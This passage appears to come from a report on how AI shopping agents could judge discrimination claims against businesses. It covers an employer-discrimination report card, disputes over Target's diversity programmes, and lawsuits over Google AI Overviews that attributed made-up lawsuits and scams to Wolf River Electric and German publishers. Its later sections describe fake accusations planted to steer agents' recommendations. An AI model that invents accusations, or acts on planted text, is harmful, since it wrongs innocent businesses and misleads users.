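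Ranking the employers from 1 to 97 would be less reliable than grading them. The researchers estimate that such a ranking would put 27% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random ranking. An agent that finds such a ranking should ignore small differences in rank.

Kline and colleagues also tried their method on the 76 first names in the experiment. They graded the names by how often employers contacted applicants with those names, without telling the program which names were Black. The two resulting grades still partly matched race. The better grade included 35 of the 38 white names and 18 of the 38 Black names.

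Which companies get the worst grade depends a good deal on the threshold. At 80%, two companies get it. At 77%, twelve more do. At 76%, the grades split differently and only Genuine Parts gets the worst one. The experiment's results are the same in all three cases. An agent that sees only a company's grade can't tell that moving the threshold a few percentage points would have changed it.

The middle grade also doesn't mean that a company has passed. Costco received it with an estimated gap of 19% and a plausible range of 3% to 38%. For many of the 81 companies with this grade, it mostly reflects a lack of information. The grades are also relative. If every company had a tiny gap but the researchers had measured them all precisely, some company would still get the worst grade. The worst-graded companies here do have large estimated gaps, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

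### Judging a company by its industry

Industry accounts for more than half of the variation across companies in racial gaps. The average estimated gap is about 22% among car dealers and parts sellers and about 5% among food stores. The researchers therefore made a second report card that shrinks each company's result towards the average for its industry.

With industry included, there are four grades, and they capture 70% of the variation between companies, up from 25%. The share of all pairs that are misordered rises from 3.9% to 5.6%, but only because the grades now rank twice as many pairs. About one in ten of the ranked pairs is in the wrong order, down from one in seven. Simulations in the paper suggest that these error rates are slightly too low, and that 5.6% should be nearer 6.7%.

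The table shows how industry affects some of the companies. The first two columns of figures are the shares of white and Black applicants each company contacted. The estimates are on the logarithmic scale, so 0.25 is roughly 25%.

| Company | White | Black | Estimate and grade without industry | Estimate and grade with industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine Parts | 33% | 24% | 0.25, worst of three | 0.23, worst of four |
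| AutoNation | 14% | 9% | 0.23, worst | 0.29, worst |
| Nationwide | 9% | 6% | 0.19, middle | 0.10, second best |
| CarMax | 14% | 14% | 0.11, middle | 0.22, worst |
| Disney | 9% | 10% | 0.12, middle | 0.22, worst |
| Kroger | 46% | 46% | 0.02, best | 0.02, best |

Disney contacted slightly more of its Black applicants than its white ones, but it gets the worst grade because most of the Disney jobs in the experiment were in its shops, and the retailers in its industry group did badly. CarMax sells used cars, so the record of other car businesses lowers its grade. Nationwide, an insurer, benefits because banks and insurers did better than its own result would suggest.

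The 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper both sort companies into three grades without industry information and four with it. The 2023 version puts five companies in the worst of the four grades and misorders about 5% of pairs, while the 2024 version puts nine companies in that grade. This is at least partly because the researchers regrouped the industries between the two versions, and the old groups predicted companies' behaviour less well. A company could therefore fall into the worst grade because the researchers had reclassified its industry, even though they had sent no more applications.

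The best argument that this is fair to Disney is accuracy. Even without industry, Disney wouldn't be judged only on its own record, since the three-grade version also shrinks its result towards those of other companies. Kline and Walters explain why it makes sense to rely partly on the group. If no employer discriminated, any suspicious result would be bad luck, and if every employer did, there would be no need to test a particular one. When only some employers discriminate, it is reasonable to combine an employer's own results with what is known about employers like it.

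Grading a company partly by its industry looks uncomfortably like the behaviour the report card is meant to expose. An employer who marks down a Black applicant because of some average for Black workers is also using a group to fill a gap in the evidence about an individual, and the law forbids this even if the average is correct. The comparison is imperfect, because companies are not people, industry is not a protected trait, and Disney can change how it hires. But Disney can't change how other retailers hire, and if it already treats applicants equally, their hiring makes its grade worse than it should be. Kline and colleagues accept that using industry may make the estimates worse for companies unlike the rest of their industry.

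Whether this matters depends on how the grade is used. A regulator choosing whom to investigate should consider a company's industry, because an innocent company can clear itself during the investigation. A shopper who wants to avoid complicity and is choosing between two equally good shops can reasonably consider it too. Industry is a poor basis for punishment or a warning. If an agent says anything about Disney, it should report that Disney's own results showed no sign of bias against Black applicants, and that the bad grade comes mainly from other retailers.

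The same problem arises when an agent makes its own inferences. An agent that concludes a small garage probably discriminates because car businesses did badly in this experiment has no evidence about the garage itself. The experiment tested only large companies, and results varied even among the car businesses it tested.

### Catching a single discriminating job

The report card needed up to 1,000 applications per company. In *Reasonable Doubt* (*Econometrica*, 2021), Kline and Walters used data from three earlier correspondence experiments to study how much a regulator could learn from far fewer applications, sent to a single job.

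In one of them, Kline and Walters estimate that 17% of jobs discriminated by race. Among jobs that received two white and two Black applications and called both white applicants but neither Black one, they estimate that at least 85% were discriminating. Four applications can therefore raise the probability of discrimination from 17% to at least 85%, a larger increase than most accusations could justify. But few jobs produce such a clear pattern, and it is hard to identify discriminating employers reliably with only four applications.

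The researchers calculate that, with ten applications per job, a regulator could detect 7% to 10% of the jobs where employers discriminate while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2% of the others. Employers discriminate in about 170 of every 1,000 jobs. The regulator would correctly flag 12 to 17 of those and wrongly flag fewer than two of the other 830, so at least seven in eight of its accusations would be right.

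It would also miss 153 to 158 of the 170 jobs that discriminate. If a job isn't flagged, the probability that it discriminates falls only from 17% to about 16%, so an agent learns almost nothing from the lack of a flag. Strict standards of proof usually miss many cases, but here researchers can estimate how many, which they can't do for Yelp's higher alert.

These figures come from a simplified model in which a job either discriminates or doesn't. The researchers also considered a more cautious regulator, who doesn't trust the model and prepares for the worst case consistent with the data. That regulator would investigate only slightly fewer jobs, which suggests the conclusions don't depend too heavily on the model.

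If managers discriminate when filling 17% of the jobs at a supermarket chain, the chain as a whole will have a gap even though most of its managers treat applicants equally. The 17% figure is therefore compatible with the report card's assumption that every company has at least a small gap. It also means that a boycott of the whole chain would mostly hurt shops whose managers did nothing wrong.

### After the researchers named the companies

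In June 2023, Kline and colleagues published their grades without the companies' names, which they planned to release after peer review. They released the names in April 2024, and the *American Economic Review* published the paper that August. Genuine Parts told the *New York Times* that it was always evaluating its practices to ensure inclusivity. AutoNation did not comment.

The researchers caution that their estimates are not a legal assessment that any company broke the law. American agencies often use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that counts it as evidence of discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The researchers estimate that AutoNation and Genuine Parts contacted Black applicants at just under 80% of the rate for white applicants. Kline and colleagues say only that contact rates in the experiment "may have violated this standard", and that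 the legal status of such experiments remains unclear. An agent shouldn't describe the worst grade as an official finding, because no court or agency issued it and the companies had no hearing.

Even so, the evidence against Genuine Parts is strong. Its measured gap is nearly five times its standard error, and chance would be very unlikely to produce a ratio that high even once among 97 companies. The probability that Genuine Parts favoured white names during the experiment is surely well above 80%, so the evidence would meet an 80% standard of proof for what the company did at the time. It is a much better basis for a warning than a customer's review, although it doesn't show that the company still favours white names.

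The data are more than five years old, and much of the experiment took place during the pandemic. Some of the companies have since changed greatly. Bed Bath & Beyond, which is in the middle grade, went bankrupt in 2023, and the online retailer Overstock bought its name. An agent that matched companies to grades by name alone would judge today's Bed Bath & Beyond by the hiring practices of a different company.

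The researchers thought regulators might use the grades to choose which companies to investigate. Many of the badly graded companies were federal contractors, and the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs then monitored contractors' hiring for racial discrimination. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that gave the office this power. But the researchers had already expected enforcement to be slow, and suggested that the reactions of "employees, customers, and leaders" might do more. An agent that tells a customer about a grade is doing something they hoped for, but refusing to buy because of one goes further, since the grades describe only how companies respond to applications for entry-level jobs, not pay, promotion or how a shop treats its Black customers.

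### What other ratings measure

The experiment also tested for sex discrimination, and a company's race grade is a poor predictor of how it treats women. On average, employers contacted men and women about equally often, but some strongly favored men and others strongly favored women. Builders FirstSource, which sells building materials, contacted 11% of men and 2% of women. Ascena, which owned the Ann Taylor clothing shops, contacted 21% of men and 42% of women. Car dealers and parts sellers, the worst industry for race, had almost no gap between the sexes. If an agent combined the grades into one discrimination score, it could steer a user who asked about racism away from a company because that company prefers women.

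Most ratings an agent finds won't come from experiments. The Human Rights Campaign, an American LGBTQ+ rights organisation, publishes the Corporate Equality Index, which scores employers out of 100 on criteria such as non-discrimination policies, benefits and training. Much of the information comes from a survey the companies fill in themselves, and hundreds get full marks.

A rating like this is good evidence when a user wants to know, for example, whether an employer offers health insurance to same-sex partners. The policy is then the conduct in question, and a company would be foolish to lie about something its employees can check. The rating is much weaker evidence about how managers treat people, because a survey about policies can't show whether managers follow them. Nearly every company on the report card presumably had a written policy against racial discrimination in 2019, and some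 of them still contacted white applicants far more often.

Policy ratings can also change when an employer's treatment of its employees hasn't. The hardware chain Lowe's stopped taking part in the index in 2024, and an agent could mistake the missing score for evidence that Lowe's had begun to treat gay employees worse. Researchers tested Lowe's for racial discrimination without asking the company. It contacted 36% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants, and it has one of the 14 best grades.

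## Agreed facts, disputed wrong: Target and diversity programmes

Target, an American chain of nearly 2,000 discount stores, also got one of the 14 best grades for race. Since January 2025, Black civil rights leaders have boycotted it for giving up its diversity goals, while Florida has sued it over the risks of the diversity programmes it used to have. An agent that looks Target up will find many accusations. In the biggest disputes about race, the parties agree almost entirely on what Target did but disagree about whether it was wrong.

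### One retailer, several accusations

Kline and colleagues sent Target 974 applications, and it contacted 20% of the white applicants and 20% of the Black ones. Their model estimates Target's racial gap at about 5%, with a plausible range from zero to 10%. Target contacted 23% of men and 18% of women, although chance could explain the difference. Press coverage such as TechTarget's *White-sounding names have edge in hiring, bias study says* left out the result for sex.

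The experiment ended in April 2021, when Target was expanding its diversity programmes. After the murder of George Floyd in 2020, Target had promised to increase the representation of Black staff by 20% over three years. In 2021 it pledged more than $2 billion for Black-owned businesses by the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The good grade therefore can't show how Target hires now that the goals have ended.

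On 24 January 2025, Target (2025) announced that it was ending its three-year diversity goals, which according to PBS had included hiring and promoting more women and members of racial minorities. It was also leaving outside diversity surveys such as the Corporate Equality Index and renaming its "Supplier Diversity" team "Supplier Engagement". These facts are about as certain as facts about a company can be, because they come from Target itself.

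Six days later, activists outside Target's Minneapolis headquarters called for a national boycott (Karnowski, *Target hit with national boycott call over decision to drop DEI initiatives*, 2025). One of them, the civil rights lawyer Nekima Levy Armstrong, wanted the company to keep its promises. Jamal Bryant, a pastor in the Atlanta area, started another boycott for Lent. Black Information Network's *Target Faced Two DEI Boycotts* (2026) lists his four demands: complete the $2 billion investment, deposit $250 million in Black-owned banks, set up retail training centres at historically Black colleges, and restore some of the diversity commitments.

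Bryant ended his boycott in March 2026 and claimed victory. Target said it had not reversed any policies and was only completing its existing $2 billion pledge, according to Axios' *Boycott over Target's diversity pullback ends, activists say* (2026). In TheGrio's *Dr. Jamal Bryant announces end to his nationwide Target boycott* (2026), Bryant calls Belonging, a current Target programme, "essentially DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), while Levy Armstrong says the boycott has "no results to show for it". The two boycotters knew the same facts but disagreed about whether Target had put things right. Levy Armstrong was still boycotting in June, after Target had reported better-than-expected sales, according to *Target's sales may be up* (Wicker, 2026).

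Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Target in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reported his allegation that the company had failed to disclose "the known risks" of its diversity and Pride month initiatives. Target's *Item 3. Legal Proceedings* describes two shareholder class actions, apparently including Florida's, which a court combined in July 2025 and moved to Minnesota that November. Uthmeier dislikes the programmes themselves, which he associated with "radical leftist ideology", but the suits accuse Target of misleading investors, not of discriminating against anybody. A statement by the Florida Attorney General says that a judge in an earlier case ruled that Target "may have violated federal securities laws", but the judge had only refused to dismiss that case.

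Target faced two more accusations in the late summer of 2026. *Teachers call for Target boycott over ICE response* (MPR News, 2026) reports one from a teachers' union, and *Store director claims Target fired him for reporting race discrimination* (Romero, 2026) reports one from a former manager.

| Accuser | Act the accuser objects to | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Levy Armstrong | Target ended its diversity goals | Whether that was wrong |
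| Bryant, until March 2026 | Target ended the goals and had not finished its promised investment | Whether ending the goals was wrong, and how much Target had invested |
| Florida and other shareholders | Target hid the risks of its diversity and Pride initiatives from investors | Whether it misled them |
| American Federation of Teachers | Target did not call for an end to the surge of federal immigration agents in its home city | Whether a retailer should have |
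| Former store director | Target fired him for reporting race discrimination | Why it fired him |

An agent that added all of these together as accusations of discrimination would make a serious mistake. Levy Armstrong objects to Target dropping its diversity programmes, while Uthmeier objects to how it ran them, so people who agree with one will usually disagree with the other. Only the former director's claim is an ordinary accusation that more evidence could settle.

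### Two ideas of discrimination

Suppose researchers sent Target another 100,000 applications and found no racial gap. Levy Armstrong and a critic of diversity goals could both accept the result. Levy Armstrong could still think Target had broken its word to Black workers and customers, and the critic could still object to giving managers a racial goal to meet.

Legal scholars call the two ideas behind this disagreement anticlassification and antisubordination. The first is that discrimination means treating people differently because of their race, whichever race benefits. The second is that it means keeping a disadvantaged group down, so a programme that helps such a group is not discrimination, and abandoning the programme may make discrimination worse. Turning away Black hotel guests is wrong on both views, but a goal of hiring more Black staff is suspect under anticlassification and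 often admirable under antisubordination.

Evidence could still narrow the dispute. Some critics would object less if they learned that no manager had ever rejected a white applicant to meet Target's goals, as would some boycotters if they learned that Black hiring had held steady since the goals ended. But many critics object to having the goals at all, and many boycotters object to ending them, whatever the results.

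Federal policy has moved a long way towards anticlassification. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a straight woman alleged that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her because of her sexual orientation, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. Because she belonged to a majority group, lower courts had required her to produce extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. It didn't decide whether her employer had discriminated or whether diversity programmes are lawful.

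The EEOC has been more direct, warning employers in March 2025 that a diversity programme can break the law if it leads them to make any employment decision even partly because of race or sex. It later sued for documents in an investigation of Nike, and dropped the suit in August 2026 after saying that Nike had complied (Claims Journal, *Anti-Bias Agency Says Nike Complied With Subpoena, Drops Lawsuit*, 2026). Covert's critical account, *Trump Admin Wants to Make It Easier for White Men to Sue* (2026), describes the agency's move to rescind a rule that stood in the way of such suits. CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws* reports that the Justice Department found the EEOC itself had violated civil rights law because its guidelines had pressured employers to consider race, so an agent that treated every official finding of discrimination as conclusive would have to avoid the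 EEOC too.

### A test an agent could apply

An agent can separate the two kinds of dispute in three steps:

1. Write down the act, leaving out words such as "racist" and "discriminated".
2. Ask whether informed people on both sides agree that it happened.
3. Ask whether they agree that it was wrong.

If they disagree at the second step, the agent has a question of fact, and can estimate a probability and compare it with the standard of proof. If they agree at the second step but disagree at the third, the accusation is a contested claim. The formula doesn't help much then, because the agent's probability that the conduct was wrong would reflect the moral opinions the model picked up in training. Suppose the agent is certain that Target ended its goals and gives a 50% probability that this was wrong. That would exceed the 33% that was enough for a warning in the earlier example, but another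 developer's model might give 10% after reading the same pages.

Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong for a business owner to call a customer a racial slur. An owner accused of this often denies it, so the dispute is about whether it happened, and a recording would probably settle it.

A claim about a callback gap needs more careful wording. "Genuine Parts contacted white applicants more often than Black applicants with similar CVs" describes an act that is wrong on both views of discrimination. The remaining doubts are factual, such as whether the company still does it. If the gap were among real applicants and came from a diploma requirement, it would be disparate impact. People disagree about whether unintended disparate impact is wrongful, so the claim would be at least partly contested.

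When a scholarship is open only to Black students, the sponsor advertises the rule, so there is nothing to investigate. People who hold the two views of discrimination will still disagree about whether the rule is discriminatory. In a related dispute in November 2026, the EEOC sued Sponsors for Educational Opportunity, a group that helps young people into education and careers, for documents about a law firm internship programme (Ward, 2026, *EEOC sues for documents from law firm internship program*). An agent that reads this report should not treat a suit for documents as a finding that anyone broke the law.

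The religious refusal is the hardest to describe. Everyone agreed that in 2012 Jack Phillips, who owned the Masterpiece Cakeshop in Colorado, declined to make a wedding cake for Charlie Craig and David Mullins. The couple said he had turned them away because they were gay, while Phillips said he would have sold them other baked goods and objected only to creating a cake for a same-sex wedding. Each description contains most of a moral conclusion, so the agent should use the barest wording that both sides accept, which here is "he declined to make a cake for their wedding because of his religious beliefs".

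Colorado's civil rights commission found that Phillips had broken state law. In 2018 the US Supreme Court overturned that finding by seven votes to two because the commission had shown hostility to his religion. The Court did not decide whether bakers may generally refuse such orders. An agent therefore cannot conclude from the commission's finding alone that the wrong was proven, or from the headline about the Supreme Court alone that Phillips had done nothing unlawful.

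### Four policies for contested claims

Once the agent knows that a claim is contested, it still has to decide what to do about the purchase.

The agent could follow the user's stated values. A user who says "Don't buy from Target until it restores its diversity goals" has settled the moral question, and so has one who wants to avoid companies with such goals. The agent can serve both without taking a side. But under the same policy, a bigoted user might ask the agent to avoid every shop with Black owners, and an agent that obeyed would be carrying out racial discrimination faster and more widely than the user could alone. So the developer has to make the agent refuse some instructions, which requires the developer to take a moral view. The policy also doesn't settle what the agent should do when a user says only "avoid companies that discriminate", which Levy Armstrong and Uthmeier could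 both say.

Following the law of the place avoids relying on anyone's private morality, and legislators at least answer to voters. But the law has sometimes required discrimination, as it did in the segregated American South and in South Africa under apartheid, and an agent following it there would have sided with the discriminators. The law is also unsettled on the contested claims. In *Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, under the same statute that the EEOC now reads much more strictly. In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Justice Department lawsuit against a Minneapolis schools policy meant to retain teachers of colour. He ruled on procedural grounds but expressed "grave doubts" about whether the policy was legal (Dernbach, 2026, *Judge dismisses DOJ lawsuit over Minneapolis protections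 for teachers of color*). An agent checking the law in Minneapolis would therefore find a policy still in force that a judge suspects is illegal. For refusals like Phillips's, some states protect gay customers and others don't, so an agent may not know which state's law to follow when a baker ships cakes between them.

The agent could also report the dispute without acting on it. It would tell the user that Target ended its diversity goals in 2025, that some people are boycotting it for this and that others think the goals were wrong, then place the order if the user still wants it. This respects the user, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules seem to favour it. But if the baker really is wronging gay customers, an agent that describes both sides and then sends him orders is helping him stay in business. The test makes this problem worse because it depends on what informed people think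 at the time. In 1960 many informed white Mississippians defended segregated lunch counters, so an agent of that time would have treated the wrongness of segregation as contested and kept booking tables at segregated restaurants.

One answer to part of this objection is that some facts matter to the purchase whatever the agent thinks of them. A gay couple looking for a wedding cake need to know that a particular baker won't make one for them, and the agent can tell them without judging whether his refusal is wrong. Someone buying socks has much less need to hear about Target's supplier policy, and people would soon stop using an agent that recited every political dispute about every retailer. But an agent that only reports disputes still accepts the harm to other customers.

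Acting on the developer's view is the only one of these policies under which an agent could have boycotted the segregated lunch counter without the user's instruction, at a time when the law allowed segregation. That is an advantage if the developer is right, but if it is wrong, its mistake affects millions of purchases by people who never agreed to it, and Hussain's complaint about private power fully applies. The developer's view may also change. Target promoted its diversity goals after 2020 and dropped them within days of a new president taking office, citing an "evolving external landscape". A company that sells AI agents faces similar pressure from governments and customers, and could reverse what its agents treat as discrimination just as quickly.

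For most contested claims, it seems best for the agent to follow the user's stated values, ask when they are unclear, and briefly report the facts when the dispute bears on the purchase. The developer still has to apply its own view to refuse a user who wants to avoid Black-owned shops, and to decide when a dispute is so one-sided that it no longer counts as contested. A developer should publish where it draws those lines so that users and sellers can object.

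## Accusations an AI system invents: Wolf River Electric and the Munich judgment

In the main disputes over Target, the two sides agree on what the company did, but Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, says it lost customers over a lawsuit that never existed. On 2 September 2024, its employees found a Google AI Overview (the AI-written summary above the search results) stating that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies, but not Wolf River.

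An AI system combined several pages, drew a conclusion that none of them supported, and presented it in the overview as if it were reporting a lawsuit. An AI agent that searches the web can make the same mistake and may cancel an order before anyone notices.

### How the accusation moved

Wolf River Electric sued Google in March 2025. The complaint in its *Summons* (2025) goes through the first four sources the overview cited.

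| Source | Subject | What it contains about Wolf River, according to the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| *Minnesota Star Tribune* article | Homeowners hit with hidden fees for solar panels | No mention of a lawsuit by the attorney general |
| Angie's List review | A customer's review | Nothing about a lawsuit or hidden fees |
| Attorney general's announcement, April 2022 | A lawsuit involving ten solar-related parties | Nothing at all |
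| KROC News story, April 2022 | The same lawsuit | Nothing at all |

The complaint lists several things that the *Star Tribune* article doesn't state about Wolf River, but it doesn't claim that the article leaves the company out, so the article probably names it. If so, the AI system had one page that mentioned Wolf River alongside unhappy solar customers, and two about the attorney general suing solar companies. When someone searched for "wolf river electric lawsuit", the system apparently combined these pages and replaced the defendants with Wolf River.

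Google's system may have worked differently, but this explanation also fits the other answers in the complaint, which combined details of a real case with the wrong defendant. One dated the lawsuit to 2022. Another dated it to March 2024 and called Wolf River one of several "solar lending companies". The attorney general did sue four solar lenders that month, but Wolf River doesn't lend money.

James Keene's lawsuit against Google seems to involve a similar mix-up. Keene befriended the convicted kidnapper Larry Hall in prison on behalf of the FBI, a story later dramatised in the television series *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation that AI Overviews described him as serving life without parole, which is Hall's sentence.

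The false claim about Wolf River also produced what looked like further evidence. Google's search box suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed only the company's name. In February 2025, a Reddit user repeated that the attorney general was suing the company. Some AI answers advised dissatisfied customers to contact the attorney general, and the company alleges that several did. An agent that later found the overview, the Reddit post and these customers' complaints could have counted them as three sources for a lawsuit that nobody had filed.

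### What Wolf River says it lost

The complaint describes four customers who turned the company down in March 2025 after seeing the claim, or lawsuits they believed were real. Their projects were worth about $390,000 in total, including $174,000 from a non-profit and $150,000 from a customer who left even though Wolf River's chief executive had explained that the claim was false.

The company's estimates of its total losses are far larger. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes both a letter claiming $24.7 million for 2024 alone and a later estimate of $110 million to $210 million. No court has tested any of these figures.

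Google moved the case to federal court in June 2025. On 9 January 2026, a federal judge sent it back to the Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it. He did not rule on whether Google had libelled the company. Google said mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had acted quickly to fix this one, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. But a search in November 2025 still produced the claim.

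The case for treating a warning as a mild sanction assumed that users would check the accusation. If the allegations are true, that case is weaker, because the customer with the $150,000 contract left even after hearing directly from the chief executive. A warning about an official lawsuit may therefore harm an innocent business almost as much as a refusal, so an agent should have nearly as much evidence to warn as to refuse.

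### The Munich judgment

In January 2026, someone searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a German publisher's online shop, together with "Betrugsmasche" (German for "scam"), a word Google's search box had suggested adding. The AI Overview answered "Yes" and linked the publisher and its subsidiary to companies accused of trapping customers in subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

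The two publishers sued, and the Munich Regional Court I ruled mostly in their favour on 28 May 2026, in case 26 O 869/26. The court treated the overviews as Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026), rejecting Google's argument that it was only displaying other people's information and was responsible only if it ignored notice of an obvious violation. Google's AI system had worded and organised the answers, which contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked those claims against the pages without contacting anyone. The judges also pointed out that the publishers couldn't have sued the linked websites for claims the websites never made.

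Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that people who make a damaging statement remain responsible for it even if readers could discover that it is false. A newspaper is similarly responsible for its front page, because some people read no further. The overviews contained no sign that they might be unreliable, so a prominent disclaimer might help the defendant in another case. But the judges thought an overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In Wolf River's case, there was a note calling generative AI "experimental", but the company alleges that readers saw it only if they clicked "Show more".

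Google also submitted negative customer reviews of the publishers as evidence. The court held that Google had to prove the factual claims because they were so damaging, and that reviews by unknown users did not prove them. The reviews also complained mainly about service and undelivered orders, not about subscriptions that customers had unknowingly taken out. An agent that read a few hundred reviews and concluded that a hotel discriminates could make both mistakes, by assuming the reviews are true and by reading into them an accusation the reviewers never made.

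The court treated the statement that the publishers were known for dubious practices as an opinion, but banned it because it rested on a false connection to other companies. It also gave the opinion less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express a person's conviction. In the Oberlin case, the trial judge had protected the chant "Gibson's is racist" as opinion. A developer whose agent calls a hotel racist can't count on similar protection in Munich if the agent has the facts wrong.

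The injunction forbids Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court refused to ban a claim that the publishers worked with a debt collection agency, because it was not damaging enough for Google to have to prove it, and the publishers hadn't disproved it. The ruling is preliminary. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal, and Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Germany* lists the injunction as in force.

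American plaintiffs have had less success so far. A Georgia court dismissed the radio host Mark Walters's suit against OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist who read ChatGPT's false claim about him hadn't believed it, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025). Wolf River, by contrast, says its customers did believe the AI's claim about the company. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a suit alleging that Google's AI tools had invented sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions against him. The opinion, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), required only that his claim be possible and did not decide whether his allegations were true.

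All of these cases concern statements. An agent that silently moves a wrongly accused hotel from first place to ninth makes no statement about the hotel, so the hotel probably can't sue for libel even if it finds out. Developers who fear libel suits may therefore prefer silent sanctions to warnings, although a warning lets the user and the hotel challenge the mistake.

### From fraud to discrimination

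The same mix-ups could easily happen with discrimination claims, although these cases are not about discrimination. A news story about a racist incident may name the business where it happened, a business that condemned it and a similar business down the road. One franchised hotel may turn guests away while another with the same brand but a different owner does not. In either situation, an agent that reads quickly could blame the wrong business.

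The claim about Wolf River was unusually easy to check, because the attorney general either had sued the company or hadn't. A claim that a hotel is being sued for discrimination is equally easy to check, but a claim that it discriminates is harder, because much of the evidence may not be public. If an agent searches the court records and finds nothing, it has good evidence that the hotel isn't being sued but very little that it doesn't discriminate.

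The publishers could also disprove the central claim by showing they had no connection to the companies named in the overview. For a contested claim, such as the one about Target's diversity goals, documents can prove only what the business did.

### How often AI answers go beyond their sources

Recent tests suggest that unsupported claims are common. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess about 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading citations, in 31% of them. Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) found that when GPT-4o answered medical questions using web search, the sources it cited failed to support about 30% of its individual statements.

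In early 2026, the AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews for the *New York Times*. About nine in ten answers to short factual questions were correct, but for more than half of the correct ones, the linked pages did not fully support the answer, so an unsupported answer is often true. These tests did not measure how often AI systems accuse the wrong business, and that rate may well be different.

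Even a low rate of invented accusations would matter, because most businesses have never faced a discrimination suit. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 hotels out of 1,000 have faced one. An agent correctly flags 18 of them, but also wrongly attributes a suit to 1% of the other 980, or about ten. Roughly one in three of the 28 hotels it flags has never been sued.

Suppose also that a real suit makes it 40% probable that a hotel discriminates, while an invented one leaves the probability at its prior of 10%. If the agent believes a hotel has been sued, the probability that it discriminates is then about 29%, below the 33% that was enough for a warning in the earlier example. If the agent checks the court record and finds the suit, the probability rises to 40% and the agent should give the warning. If there is no suit, the probability falls to 10% and the agent should say nothing.

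### Four checks before acting

An agent should make four checks before it relies on its own inference that a business faces a lawsuit or an official finding.

| Check | What the agent does | Error it would have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Match the legal name, address and trade | The Munich overviews linked the publishers to unrelated companies |
| Primary record | Open the court filing or official announcement and look for the business | The attorney general's announcement never mentions Wolf River |
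| Role | Confirm that the business is the defendant | An overview gave Keene the sentence of the man he befriended |
| Date and outcome | Find when the case began and how it ended | Different answers dated the suit against Wolf River to 2022 and 2024 |

The identity check should come first because the others depend on it. Wolf River's legal name is LTL LED, LLC, so an agent that searched court records only for "Wolf River Electric" might miss a lawsuit against the company.

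Even when an agent has found a real case about the right business, the business's role in the case matters. Gibson's Bakery appears in hundreds of pages about racism and a lawsuit, but it was the plaintiff. An agent that checked only for a lawsuit involving accusations of racism could avoid the bakery for having sued over those accusations. The outcome matters too, since a court may have overturned a finding of discrimination, as happened with Masterpiece Cakeshop.

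The agent has to compare its claim with the text of the record. Asking an AI system to confirm the claim is not enough, since at least five different searches about Wolf River produced some version of the same false claim about a lawsuit. If the agent can't find the record, or the record doesn't name the business as a defendant, it should drop the claim. Adding "reportedly" wouldn't help, because the first overview about Wolf River began with "According to recent news reports".

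A lawsuit that passes all four checks is still not an official finding, and the checks offer less protection against people who publish pages to deceive agents.

Sometimes an agent suspects discrimination but knows of no accusation, perhaps because every employee in a restaurant's photographs is white. It then has no record to check or defendant's identity to confirm. The agent can look for customers' or workers' accounts, but if it finds none, it has no good reason to warn the user or avoid the restaurant.

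## Planted accusations and attempts to steer AI recommendations

Checking names and court records catches invented lawsuits. Planted claims are false or misleading accusations published to steer buyers or their agents, and these checks are much less effective against them because whoever plants a claim can choose a story that would leave no record.

### Who gains from a planted claim

If an agent avoids one of a town's two hotels because of an accusation of racism, the other hotel gets its guests, so a competitor has a reason to invent an accusation. An extortionist may invent one to make the owner pay for its removal. A campaigner may believe that a hotel is racist and make up an incident so that other people will act. Campaigners are probably the hardest to catch, because no money changes hands and people who share their opinion of the hotel will repeat the story in good faith.

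Scammers already use bad reviews to extort businesses. In 2022, the *New York Times* reported that restaurants in San Francisco, Chicago and New York, some with Michelin stars, had received bursts of one-star ratings from people who had never eaten there. The restaurants then received emails that each demanded a $75 gift card and threatened more bad ratings. Those ratings didn't accuse anyone of racism, but the extortionists could easily have added a sentence that did. Yelp reports that in 2025 it prevented extortion scams that affected local businesses on other review sites, but doesn't say how many.

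AI has made such text easier to write. In 2025, Yelp's software filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected AI-written reviews, compared with about 22 million reviews submitted. Yelp doesn't report how many of the filtered reviews were negative or false. Some may have been true, since a guest who writes poor English might use an AI tool to describe something that really happened.

Disproving a planted claim takes much longer than writing one. Suppose a review alleges that a clerk told a Black guest the hotel was full when it wasn't. If the review gives a date, the hotel can look up how many rooms were free that night, but that doesn't show what the clerk said. If it gives no date or name, the hotel has nothing to look up. Many true accusations also leave out these details, so their absence doesn't show that a review was planted.

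A US Federal Trade Commission rule in effect since October 2024 forbids businesses from writing or selling reviews by people who don't exist or never used the service, including reviews written with AI. It also forbids them from paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. The penalty can exceed $50,000 per violation. The rule covers a hotel that buys fake complaints about its rival, but not a campaigner who sells nothing, and it probably does little to deter extortionists in other countries.

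### Whether published text can move a recommendation

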